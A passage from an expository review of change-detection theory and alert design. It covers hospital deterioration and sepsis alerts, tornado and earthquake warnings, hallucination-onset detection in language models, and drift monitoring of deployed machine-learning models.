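In one example, the model predicts that an agent's move to the right succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%, but wind has raised the true probability to 95%. One fair bet multiplies the money by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure. If the agent keeps moving right, the money would take about 100 moves to grow a hundredfold and about 155 to grow a thousandfold. Waiting for the larger gain makes the limit on false alarms ten times stricter and delays the alarm by about 50 moves, so the delay again grows logarithmically as the limit tightens.

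### Dependent data and opponents

The simple formula treats each observation as independent given the state of the system, but a patient's readings at 10:00 and 11:00 are closely related. For dependent data, Tze Leung Lai proved a similar result in which the rate of new evidence, given everything already seen, replaces D. That rate can be far lower when new readings mostly repeat the old ones, so measuring more often then helps little. In a simple model where successive readings have a correlation of 0.9, after the first reading affected by a lasting shift, each new one adds only a nineteenth as much evidence of the shift as an independent reading would. For a shift of half a standard deviation, a tenfold cut in false alarms then adds about 350 readings to the delay instead of 18.

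*Targeted Event Detection* simulates data whose average and spread stay the same during an event, while the shape of the distribution changes. A general-purpose change test, applied to a sliding window of 20 observations, barely beat random alarms at very low false-alarm rates and did worse than random at moderate ones. Successive windows share most of their data, so if one is below the threshold, the next probably is too, whereas random alarms have an independent chance of firing at every step. A detector that used the known shape of the data during events did much better than either the general-purpose test or random alarms.

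The same work distinguishes a change from an event. When a new kind of harmless object appears in a stream of camera images, the data changes, and a perfect change detector would find that change quickly. But the detection would be a false alarm for a guard who cares only about intruders.

An attacker might also choose when the change happens. Lorden's worst-case measure already allows for this, since Moustakides later showed that it equals the delay against an attacker who sees all the data and picks the worst moment. It does not cover an attacker who also chooses the size of the change. Shifting the data by a tenth of a standard deviation instead of half reduces D by a factor of 25, so each tenfold cut in false alarms adds 460 observations of delay instead of 18. An attack that needs less time than that will usually be over before the alarm.

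### The onset of hallucination in language models

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies the theory to text from language models, which sometimes hallucinate, or make things up. Itkin tested detectors on 2,700 answers from a public collection in which people had marked the hallucinated passages, and 943 of the answers had at least one. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and onset is the first token of the first marked passage. The detectors use 33 measurements per token, including the probability the model assigned to it.

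From the difference between these measurements in faithful and hallucinated text, Itkin estimated D at 3.5 per token. At γ = 100, the formula gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens. The results were much slower:

| Detector at γ = 100 | Onsets caught | Average delay for those caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, one token at a time | 31% | 30.8 tokens |
| Decision trees, one token at a time | 40% | 17.9 tokens |
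| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 24% | 11.5 tokens |

The recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens, looks fastest, but it also caught the fewest onsets, and the averages leave out those it missed. When Itkin counted each missed onset as a delay lasting to the end of the answer, the averages were 56 to 66 tokens, about half the length of a typical answer. (The paper's summary says that every detector caught under a third of onsets, but the decision trees caught 40%.)

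A hallucinated passage lasts about 11 tokens on average, so even the quickest alarms tend to come around the time it ends. This set-up also has no precursor period, because the harm begins at the onset the detector is meant to find. A correct alarm therefore comes at the onset at best, and otherwise after it. It can still be useful if the service briefly delays showing the text to the reader.

At γ = 100, a faithful answer of typical length, about 120 tokens, would trigger more than one false alarm on average. Limiting false alarms to one faithful answer in a hundred would require a γ of around 10,000, which is 100 times higher. Even raising γ from 50 to 200 increased the recurrent network's average delay from 9.0 to 13.3 tokens. The network also caught more onsets, 32% instead of 19%, probably because an alarm before the onset counts as a miss and a stricter threshold prevents many such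 early alarms.

The 1.3-token minimum is best read as "a token or two". Itkin treats it as a hard floor, which is too strong because the formula can be far from the true minimum at γ = 100, as the CUSUM table shows. The estimate of D is also uncertain. Another method gave 2.8, and Itkin acknowledges that measurements for neighbouring tokens are correlated, which would make the true minimum longer.

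That still leaves a large gap, and Itkin traces most of it to the detector's score, which combines the 33 measurements into one number. The score contained only 0.78 units of evidence per token instead of 3.5, which alone would raise the predicted delay to 5.9 tokens, about half the observed 11.5. Neighbouring scores are strongly correlated, but the standard long-run correction for correlation would predict a delay of about 126 tokens. Itkin therefore attributes the remaining factor of two to the short time scale, because the alarm comes too soon after the onset for either long-run formula to be accurate. Adding a check against five alternative answers to the same prompt put more information into the measurements, but the retrained detector was no faster. The delay depends on how much evidence the score extracts, which can be much less than the data contain.

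## What an earlier warning is worth

The theory gives only the delay that comes with each cut in false alarms. Whether the cut is worth the delay depends on how much harm people could prevent with an earlier warning, and on how much they lose by responding when nothing is wrong.

### The decision rule

Suppose a response costs C, whether the alert is right or wrong, and averts a loss of L if the event really is coming. An alert is then worthwhile when

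probability of the event × L > C

The best threshold is therefore a probability of C ÷ L. If a response costs 2 units and averts a loss of 40, the ward should respond to any patient whose risk is above 5%. Alerting is the right decision even for patients just over that line, although 19 in 20 of them will turn out fine.

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the Advance Alert Monitor, a system used by Kaiser Permanente, a large American health-care provider. It issues an alert when a patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 12 hours reaches 8%. By the rule above, that threshold is right if the harm averted by a correct alert is 12.5 times the burden of a response.

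L usually shrinks as the event approaches. If an alert 12 hours ahead averts 40 units of loss but one an hour ahead averts only 10, the same two-unit response needs a probability of 5% at 12 hours and 20% at one hour. (A monitor doesn't know how much time is left, so in practice it has to average L over the possible times.)

The rule compares alerting now with never alerting, but a monitor can also wait for another reading. Suppose a reading in six hours will be abnormal for 80% of the patients who are heading for deterioration and 10% of the others, and the ward would respond only to abnormal readings. Waiting prevents most false alerts, but the patients who needed help get it later or not at all. The table gives the risk above which alerting at once is better.

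| Loss averted by an alert now | Loss averted by an alert six hours later | Alert now if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 19% |
| 40 | 30 | 10% |
| 40 | 20 | 7% |
| 40 | 10 | 5.4% |
| 40 | 0 | 5% |

If waiting six hours doesn't reduce the benefit of treatment, the ward should wait unless the risk is already at least 19%. The faster the benefit disappears, the lower the threshold should be, down to 5% when a later alert would be useless. A hospital that can still treat patients effectively at short notice can therefore use a higher threshold than one that can't.

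L is rarely known, and how fast it falls is known even less often. Sepsis is one of the better-studied cases. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) cites research on septic shock in which each hour of delay was associated with a 3.6% to 9.9% increase in mortality.

### Scoring monitors by the harm they prevent

Kleinman and Abrams argue that time is only a stand-in for the illness and death that an early alarm prevents. Their measure counts the cases still to come on the day of detection. They divide this count by a constant, k, to give each detection a weight of at most 1. They then average the weights over the simulated outbreaks and multiply sensitivity by that average. In the strictest version, k is the number of cases in the largest outbreak.

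Suppose a detector finds an outbreak of 1,000 people with 600 cases still to come, and an outbreak of 100 people with 90 still to come. With k at 1,000, the weights are 0.6 and 0.09. If the weight were the share of cases prevented, the small outbreak would count for more (0.9 against 0.6), although detecting it prevented 510 fewer cases. With k at 100, the weights are 1 and 0.9, so the two detections count almost equally. Kleinman and Abrams suggest the strict version for deciding whether to set up a surveillance system, and a smaller k for choosing between detection methods.

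This gives a value for L but none for C. False alarms appear only on the other axis of the curve.

The 2019 PhysioNet challenge, a public competition to predict sepsis in intensive care, used a single score that rewarded early alerts and penalised false ones. Algorithms decided every hour whether to raise an alert. For a patient who developed sepsis, an alert earned points from 12 hours before onset to 3 hours after it, with the most at 6 hours before. An alert more than 12 hours ahead lost a small amount, and failing to alert lost increasingly more from 6 hours before onset. For a patient who never developed sepsis, each hour with an alert lost a small amount. The organisers then rescaled the total so that an algorithm that never alerts scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

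Onset could be defined as the moment a doctor first ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. Lead time would then be more meaningful in one respect, because an alert six hours before onset would have come before the doctor visibly acted.

Hammoud, Ramakrishnan and Henry (2019), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, proved that maximising such a score is the same as weighting each hour by the difference between the points for an alert and the points for no alert. The hour of onset has 33 times the weight of the hour 12 hours before it. If a false alert in a patient without sepsis loses as many points as one that comes too early, an algorithm should alert in the hour of onset whenever the chance of sepsis is above about 3%.

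Because false alerts were penalized so lightly, the best-scoring threshold was a low one. At that threshold, the model raised a false alert for 45% of the patients without sepsis. Among the septic patients it caught, the first alert came a median of 27 hours before onset, far earlier than the scoring was meant to encourage. The competition scored each hour separately, whereas staff respond when an alert first appears. An alert that stays on for the 27 hours before onset loses a few points at the start and then earns full points for the last 12 hours. A higher threshold would not have fixed the timing, because the model gave 283 of 407 septic patients a higher risk score 15 hours before onset than at onset.

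The choice of measure also affected which algorithms looked good. In the two hospital systems that had supplied training data, algorithms with a high AUROC tended to do well on the time-weighted score, with rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.84. In a third system, which had supplied none, the correlation was 0.05. Reyna and colleagues found that AUROC ranked the algorithms in nearly the same order at all three. The correlation was probably low in the third system because the time-weighted score depends on the threshold, which the teams had set using other hospitals' patients, while AUROC does not.

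### Hospital alerts in use

All these calculations assume that an earlier alert prevents harm, and only a test on real wards can show whether it does. Such tests are uncommon. Of the 46 papers on deterioration tools in the review *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, 37 analysed past records and only one was a randomised trial.

In Kaiser's programme, nurses at a remote centre check the chart of each patient above the threshold and, if necessary, contact the hospital's rapid-response nurse. The system produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients. Kaiser switched it on at 19 hospitals, one or a few at a time, between 2016 and 2019. The researchers could therefore compare patients who crossed the threshold before their hospital had the system with those who crossed it afterwards.

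Two studies of eCART compared periods before and after hospitals began using it. *The Impact of a Machine Learning Early Warning Score on Hospital Mortality* (Winslow and colleagues, 2022) compared the same ten months of two consecutive years at four hospitals. *Multicenter impact of a real time early warning system on mortality*, a conference abstract with data up to September 2025, compared a year before adoption with a year after at seven hospitals.

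| Study | Deaths among patients above the threshold | Deaths among patients below it |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser | 20.4% without alerts, 15.8% with | No clear change |
| eCART, four hospitals | 13.9% before, 8.8% after | 0.49% before, 0.26% after |
| eCART, seven hospitals | 12.1% before, 10.3% after | 0.18% before, 0.22% after |

(Kaiser counted deaths within 30 days of the alert, and the eCART studies counted deaths in hospital.)

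Kaiser's patients were 16% less likely to die when the alerts were on, after adjustment for how ill they were and for trends over time. Mortality barely changed among patients who never crossed the threshold, which is some evidence that the programme, rather than a general improvement in care, lowered mortality. But Escobar and colleagues looked for changes in monitoring and treatment that could explain the lower mortality and found none, and they could not rule out a broad change in hospital culture.

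The four-hospital eCART study has the opposite strengths. Care did change there, since more patients went to intensive care, they went sooner, and nurses rechecked vital signs more often. But mortality also fell among low-risk patients, whom the protocol did not cover. After adjustment, the odds of death fell by 47% in that group, compared with 40% among the patients above the threshold. Something other than the alerts was probably improving survival in the second year, and it could account for the whole effect. (Few low-risk patients died, so the 47% is imprecise.)

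In the seven-hospital study, the share of patients above the threshold rose from 15.6% to 17.5%. If the additional patients were less ill than the rest of that group, they would have lowered its mortality even if the alerts had saved nobody. Counting all patients avoids this problem. Overall mortality fell from about 2.04% to 1.98%, or some 50 fewer deaths than at the old rate. The abstract's estimate was 270 fewer deaths in the group above the threshold. A difference of 50 could easily be due to chance, although the real benefit would be larger if patients in the second year were sicker overall.

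The SCREEN trial (Arabi et al., 2025) has a stronger design because it randomized the order in which wards received the alerts. It covered 60,055 ward admissions at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. The software raised a sepsis alert when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. On wards that had not yet received the alerts, the software ran silently.

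According to an appraisal by Critical Care Reviews, 3.2% of patients on wards with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% on wards without them. After adjustment for the calendar period and other differences, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alerts. There was good reason to adjust, because the trial ran through the COVID-19 pandemic and 11.8% of patients on wards with alerts had COVID-19 at admission, compared with 5.2% of patients on the other wards. But because the benefit appears only after adjustment, it depends on the statistical model being right.

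Staff treated patients more actively when alerts were visible. Among patients who triggered an alert, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when it was visible, compared with 6.8% when it was silent, and blood tests for lactate were also more common (14.2% against 10.3%). But these differences look small next to the effect on mortality. The trial's estimate of one death averted for every 206 patients screened implies about 143 deaths averted, while the percentages imply only about 330 more patients with early fluids and 170 more with an early lactate test. One death averted for every two or three extra patients given fluids would be remarkable. Either the alerts also improved care in ways these figures miss, or the adjusted estimate is too high.

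The same trial also found possible harms. With the alerts on, there were more emergency calls for cardiac arrest, more patients starting kidney replacement therapy and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often causes illness after antibiotic treatment.

Other results are mixed. Escobar and colleagues cite a smaller randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues, in which alerts shortened hospital stays but did not change mortality. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) compared outcomes in two ward areas of a British hospital before and after the introduction of automatic alerts to a rapid-response team. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263, and more of the notifications led to treatment with fluids or antibiotics. But the study had no comparison wards without alerts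 in the same period, so other changes could explain the fall in deaths.

A newer trial, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, compared 1,409 patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert with about 1,500 whom they did not. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second. The first group could have had fewer arrests even if the response did nothing, because a patient who collapses soon after an alert may do so before staff can respond. Staff may also have acted less often for patients they thought they couldn't help.

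Together, the trials make it plausible that alerts with an organised response save lives. None of them isolates the value of an extra hour of warning, because each programme introduced the alert, the training and the response at the same time.

### Tornado and earthquake warnings

Weather services have a longer record of warnings and outcomes. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter analysed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2002 in *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties* (2008). Deaths fell as lead time rose to about 15 minutes, but longer lead times brought no further reduction. That makes sense if most people need only a few minutes to reach shelter. In the decision rule, L stops growing once everyone who will take shelter has had time to do so.

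In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter tested whether false alarms lead to more tornado deaths and injuries. They used the false-alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings not followed by a tornado, or 100% minus PPV. Between 1986 and 2004, other things being equal, a one-standard-deviation increase in the local ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

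They found that false alarms and lead times had effects of about the same size, so the National Weather Service could not expect to reduce casualties just by raising or lowering its warning threshold. Only better forecasts would both reduce false alarms and lengthen lead times.

In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (2018), Harold Brooks and James Correia examined the service's record from 1986 to 2016. Until about 2006, forecasters warned of a growing share of tornadoes in advance while the false-alarm ratio slowly fell, so the forecasts were improving. In 2012 the service shortened its standard warning period and apparently put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. The false-alarm ratio then fell, but so did lead time and the share of tornadoes detected, much as happens when a hospital raises the alert threshold for a score. If Simmons and Sutter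 are right that the two effects are equal, this change would have made little difference to casualties.

There is a good case for a low threshold in earthquake warning. A warning system detects an earthquake after it has started and alerts people farther away before the shaking reaches them, but nobody can tell early on how large the earthquake will become. Sarah Minson and colleagues calculated in *The limits of earthquake early warning* (2018) that people who ask for a warning only when strong shaking is expected will often get it too late, because the system has to wait for the earthquake to grow. People willing to act on a forecast of weak shaking get more time on average.

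*The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (2019) reports that shaking varies so much from place to place that there would be many missed alerts even if an earthquake's size and location were known perfectly. Users got the best results when they could tolerate false alerts and set their alert threshold well below the level of shaking that causes damage.

Some responses to a warning involve so little loss that they are worthwhile even when damage is unlikely. If crouching under a desk means a loss of 1 unit and averts a loss of 200 when damaging shaking follows, it is worth doing at a probability of 0.5%. A factory that loses 50 units by stopping its machines, and would avert the same loss of 200, should wait for a probability of 25%. The same earthquake forecast can therefore justify different alert thresholds for different users, and a single alert will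 come too early for some and too late for others.

### Whether false alarms dull the response

False alerts waste responses, and people often assume that too many of them also teach staff to ignore true ones, an effect known in hospitals as alarm fatigue. Kleinman and Abrams write that false alarms tend to "inure responders to the importance of signals", Edelson and colleagues consider tools with many false alarms likely to be ignored, and Reyna and colleagues say that false alarms erode trust, but none of the three measured the effect.

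The hospital evidence is suggestive. Escobar and colleagues cite a study by Bedoya and colleagues in which an automated version of NEWS frustrated clinicians with excessive alerts, nurses largely ignored the score, and neither mortality nor admissions to intensive care changed. The hospitals in the newer eCART study had previously used two other scores, which also led to complaints of alarm fatigue and had no measurable benefit.

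Staff may ignore an alert because they already know about the problem, and making the alert more specific would not change that. Giannini and colleagues (2019) tested a machine-learning sepsis alert with high specificity and low sensitivity and found that it changed care only modestly, so fewer false alarms evidently don't guarantee a stronger response.

Frequent alerts do not always go unanswered, either. In the SCREEN trial, patients who triggered visible alerts had a median of three, and nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of these patients and doctors for 72%. But acknowledging an alert may take only a click, and far fewer of these patients received fluids or a lactate test soon afterwards.

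The tornado study is stronger evidence because it links false alarms to deaths across many places and years. But it did not measure whether people ignored the warnings, and areas with more false alarms may differ in ways the analysis missed, such as how easily residents can reach a solid shelter.

Kaiser uses remote nurses partly to prevent alarm fatigue, but it introduced them together with the rest of the programme, so its results don't show how much the nurses helped. A direct test would vary the false-alarm rate across similar wards, keep everything else the same, and measure how often staff act on correct alerts.

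The decision rule can include alarm fatigue as an added harm of each false alert. Suppose a false alert lowers the chance that staff act on each of the next five correct alerts by half a percentage point. With 40 units at stake each time, this raises the harm of a false alert from 2 units to 3 and the best threshold from 5% to about 7%. If the effect is ten times as strong, the harm rises to 12 units and the threshold to 24%. The best threshold can therefore depend heavily on the strength of alarm fatigue, which none of these hospital studies measured.

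## Drift alarms

A drift alarm shows only that a model's recent data differ from its earlier data. The engineer still has to find out whether the difference matters, whereas a doctor who gets an alert about a patient can examine the patient. As with clinical alerts, a stricter threshold reduces false alarms and adds delay, but it is much harder to tell which drift alarms are correct.

### What can change

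Covariate shift is drift in a model's inputs, and concept drift is drift in the relation between inputs and right answers. *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models* (Leung, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) discusses both for models that use readings from glucose sensors, where the device or its users' behaviour may change. Neither kind of drift necessarily makes a model less accurate. Checking whether performance has fallen requires comparing the model's answers with the right ones, called labels.

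*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives invented examples in which a model predicts sepsis from a patient's age alone. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, the inputs change, but the drift is harmless because the training data included many such patients and their risk is low and easy to predict. If a new microbe makes children severely ill, the mix of patients' ages may stay the same while the predictions for children become badly wrong. A monitor that tracks only the inputs would miss this.

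*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil et al., 2024) describes a real case of drift that appeared harmless. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived, and a model that looks for 14 conditions. A drift detector flagged the first wave of the pandemic, with some delay, but the model's AUROC hardly changed. That AUROC is an average over all the conditions, so it could hide a decline in one of them. In simulations of other shifts, the average scores changed by less than 3%, and the scores for single conditions were more sensitive.

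Performance can also appear to fall when the model has hardly changed. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score to estimate each patient's risk of dying or entering hospital within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, found that its PPV fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, and that 19 inputs had shifted noticeably. But when they retrained the model without the inputs they suspected of causing the drop, the drop was no smaller.

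The lower base rate explains almost all of the fall in PPV. The score flags the top 10% of patients whatever their absolute risk, and the share of patients who had an event fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Even if the score had still caught 48% of events, PPV would have fallen to 14.4%. The score remained about as good at finding high-risk patients.

### The event a drift alarm is supposed to precede

When a drift alarm's lead time is measured, several moments could count as the event it warns of. Suppose a model predicts which patients will enter hospital within 90 days. Its inputs begin to change on day 0, its error rate passes the hospital's limit on day 20, and an input monitor raises an alarm on day 30. The hospital won't have the full outcomes for the patients it scored on day 20 until day 110.

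| Reference point | Result for the alarm on day 30 |
|---|---|
| Inputs begin to change (day 0) | Detection delay of 30 days |
| Error rate passes the limit (day 20) | Lead time of −10 days |
| Labels can first show the problem (day 110) | Lead time of 80 days |

The alarm sounds after the harm has begun, but 80 days before the labels would have revealed the problem. If labels arrived within a day, that lead would vanish, and the hospital could monitor the errors directly. If they never arrived, nobody could tell whether the error rate had passed the limit, so the alarm could not be classed as true or false.

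Kore and colleagues recommend input monitoring mainly for models whose labels are late or expensive. The hospital can use an alarm to decide when to pay for labels and test the model again. Input monitoring is cheaper and faster than this test but less reliable. If the drift turns out to be harmless, the hospital will have paid for one round of labelling.

Another option is to estimate the loss in model performance without new labels. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) recreate the observed change in older, labelled data, then test the model on the altered data. This requires knowing where the change came from. A drop in recorded blood pressures, for instance, could mean that the patients are different or that a software fault is corrupting the readings. Separating the two causes generally improved the estimates on real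 datasets with simulated faults. However, the method relies on old labels, so it can't detect a new relation between inputs and answers, and the new microbe would still go unnoticed.

### How common detectors work

The population stability index, or PSI, is common in credit scoring. It sorts the values of one input into bins, such as age groups, and compares the share of cases in each bin:

PSI = sum over all bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

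Suppose ten age groups each held 10% of the old cases. If the oldest group now holds 20% and two others have fallen to 5% each, the population stability index is 0.14, which is below the usual alarm threshold of 0.2.

That threshold is the same for every batch size. In a batch of 50, each of the ten bins should hold five cases, but by chance some will hold two and others nine. Without drift, the index averages roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the batch size. That is 0.18 for a batch of 50, which is close to the threshold, and 0.045 for a batch of 200.

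The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also takes one input at a time. It compares the shares of old and new cases that fall below each possible value and uses the largest gap. If 30% of the old patients were under 50 and 42% of the new ones are, the gap at that age is 12 percentage points. The gap needed for an alarm shrinks as the batch grows. At the usual 5% significance level, it is about 19 points for a batch of 50 and 10 for a batch of 200, if the old sample is large.

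Kernel tests compare all the inputs together. The best known, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures how similar the cases are to one another. If new cases resemble each other more than they resemble old ones, the data have probably changed. To check whether this could be due to chance, the software shuffles old and new cases together many times and recalculates the difference each time. Such a test can detect that age and blood pressure no longer rise together, even if each looks normal on its own. A related method, least-squares density difference (LSDD), estimates the difference between the old and new distributions directly.

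A separate classifier, trained to tell old cases from new ones, can also detect drift. If its AUROC rises well above 0.5, the new cases differ from the old ones.

Detectors need a lot of data. Kore and colleagues raised the share of male patients in a simulation and applied a kernel test. With 4,000 X-rays, the result became significant at the 5% level once the share had risen by 40%, but with 500 it never did. They point out that a small provider might need months to take 4,000 X-rays, which adds to the detection delay. They also found that a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for detection, while patients over 65 had to increase by 30%, a difference they couldn't explain.

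### A month of false alarms

Raj Shekhar Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, compared five detectors on a public dataset of about 30,000 people with 14 inputs, such as age. He simulated 30 days of monitoring without drift, using one random batch a day, and counted the days with an alarm. He then raised the ages gradually over ten days, by a total of 5 to 20 years, and measured how long each detector took to raise an alarm. Each figure is an average over five runs, and the detection times appear to come from batches of 200.

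| Detector | Alarm days in 30 without drift, batches of 50 | Same, batches of 200 | Days to detect a 5-year shift | 10-year shift | 15-year shift | 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 0.4 | none | none | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | none | none | none | none |

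With batches of 50, PSI raised an alarm every day, so its alarms carried no information. With batches of 100 it raised one on 29 days, and with batches of 300 or more it raised none. With batches of 200 it detected the smallest shift fastest, but part of that speed may be luck, because at 1.6 false-alarm days a month it has about a one-in-four chance of raising an alarm within five days when nothing has changed. The LSDD figure of 7.0 days also makes that method look faster than it is. LSDD raised an alarm on only 8% of the days in that test, so the average probably leaves out runs in which it never raised one.

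If the ages rose evenly, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test first raised an alarm when the shift had reached 3.3 to 4.2 years, regardless of the final shift Singh used. Most of the delay was therefore the time the drift took to grow that large.

The low false-alarm counts for the other detectors are harder to accept. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks each of the 14 inputs at the 5% level, so with independent inputs it should raise at least one false alarm on 51% of days, or about 15 days in 30. Singh reports 0.2 to 0.4 for most batch sizes. MMD and LSDD each run one test a day, so they should average 1.5 false-alarm days in 30, but neither exceeds 0.6 at any batch size.

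Singh's tables show identical results with and without the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests (here 14). This holds for every detector and batch size, yet he also credits the correction with substantially reducing false alarms. He writes that it lowers sensitivity too, but his table of detection results contains no corrected figures. He gives the corrected level as about 0.007, although 0.05 ÷ 14 is about 0.0036.

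The software may have applied a correction by default, in which case both sets of figures are corrected. That would still predict about 1.5 alarm days for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Many of the inputs are categories that Singh coded as numbers, and the test raises fewer alarms than its nominal rate when many values are tied, which could explain some of the remaining shortfall. The PSI pattern is consistent with small batches, but the other counts are not reliable evidence of how often these detectors raise false alarms.

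The study also can't show whether a 20-year rise in age would have done any harm. Like most tests of drift detectors, it counts any alarm on shifted data as correct and includes no deployed model whose accuracy could fall.

### Tests for a rise in errors

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) proposed a monitor that alerts on drift only if the model gets worse. It also prevents repeated checks from increasing the chance of a false alarm.

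Before deployment, the method uses labelled cases to calculate an upper bound on the model's normal error rate. After deployment, it calculates a lower bound on the current error rate and updates it with each new label. The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance set in advance, such as five percentage points. The lower bound is loose enough to hold at all times simultaneously, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however often anyone checks. The guarantee requires independent cases and a measure of error with a fixed maximum, but no assumption about how the data may change.

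In one test, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits and set the tolerance at ten percentage points. Only shifting the digits within the image consistently did enough damage to set off the alarm, although the shift looks harmless to a person. Motion blur is just as visible but didn't consistently set off the alarm. A detector that responds to any change could have raised an alarm for both.

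*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives an expected detection delay that shrinks as the rise in a model's error rate grows. Suppose the normal error rate is 10%, the tolerance is five points, and uncertainty about the normal rate adds another 2.5 points. An alarm then requires evidence that the error rate is above 17.5%. With a 2.5% limit on false alarms from the new data, the delay formula for quickest detection gives about 80 labelled cases if the error rate has risen to 30%, and about 1,800 if it has risen to 20%.

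When the data keep changing, the method tracks the average error since deployment, so a long good record delays the point at which that average passes the limit. Suppose the error rate jumps by 20 percentage points and the tolerance is five points. The average passes the limit after another 333 cases if there were 1,000 good cases before the jump, and after 3,333 if there were 10,000. Starting a fresh test at every time point avoids this delay, but the guarantee is weaker and covers only the average time to a false alarm.

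Prinster and colleagues' system, WATCH, is faster in some settings. It ranks each prediction's error among the errors from earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. Like the monitor by Kurečka and colleagues, WATCH bets imaginary money against the assumption that nothing has changed, with a 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

To avoid alarms for harmless drift, WATCH gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones. A second monitor tracks the inputs alone. If both raise an alarm, the inputs have probably moved too far from the training data for the weighting to correct. If only the main monitor does, the relation between inputs and answers has probably changed. The guarantee assumes that the weights are right, so a poor estimate can also cause an alarm.

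Prinster and colleagues changed the relation between inputs and answers in three datasets and compared WATCH with the error test by Podkopaev and Ramdas. The table gives the average delay, measured in observations. The restarting versions allow an average of one false alarm every 20,000 observations.

| Dataset | WATCH, 1% limit | Error test, 1% limit | WATCH, restarting | Error test, restarting |
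|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the 1% limit, WATCH was three to five times as fast. Most of that advantage disappears when both methods may restart, and on the bike data there is none. WATCH still needs far less computing than the restarting error test. But its alarm means that the errors no longer follow the expected pattern, which isn't quite the same as the model getting worse.

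Both methods need a true label for each case they use. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce that need in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* by having a second model label most of the cases. They use a few true labels to estimate and remove that model's bias, so the guarantee holds even if its labels are poor.

They tested this on a small language model that answered exam-style questions. At step 200 they switched to questions it tended to get wrong, and its average error passed the tolerated level at step 280. With one true label and 15 machine-made ones per step, the alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 for the true labels alone. With GPT-4.1, the strongest labelling model they tried, it came at 450. The fastest alarm therefore came 170 steps after the error passed the tolerated level, a negative lead time. The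 default settings allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

The machine-made labels shortened the delay by an eighth to a third, which is useful but modest. In a similar test with images, a method that used no true labels raised no alarm within the period, although the error had passed the limit.

### Drift alarms in hospitals

Few studies have followed drift alarms on models in real use. These studies often use control charts, which *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes for monitoring AI in hospitals.

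Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, used such charts to monitor a model that predicts whether a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, will be positive. The model ran live in an Amsterdam hospital's records system for 12 months from October 2021, but doctors couldn't see its output. Across 3,035 emergency visits, the share of patients admitted to hospital left its normal range, probably because COVID-19 rules and treatment were changing, but the measures of the model's accuracy stayed within theirs. The researchers concluded that the model was stable and needed no correction.

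The absence of alarms is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. Each month had about 250 visits and 34 positive cultures, so the monthly AUROC could vary by about 0.05 by chance. It ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 around an average of 0.78. With normal limits at three times the chance variation, the AUROC would have had to fall below about 0.63 in a single month to raise an alarm. The chart might well have missed a lasting decline to 0.70, which would have been serious.

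One advantage of hiding the output was that the model couldn't influence its own labels. The model is meant to reduce the number of cultures doctors order for low-risk patients. Once doctors act on its predictions, those patients will have no culture results, so nobody will be able to check the low-risk predictions, which matter most.

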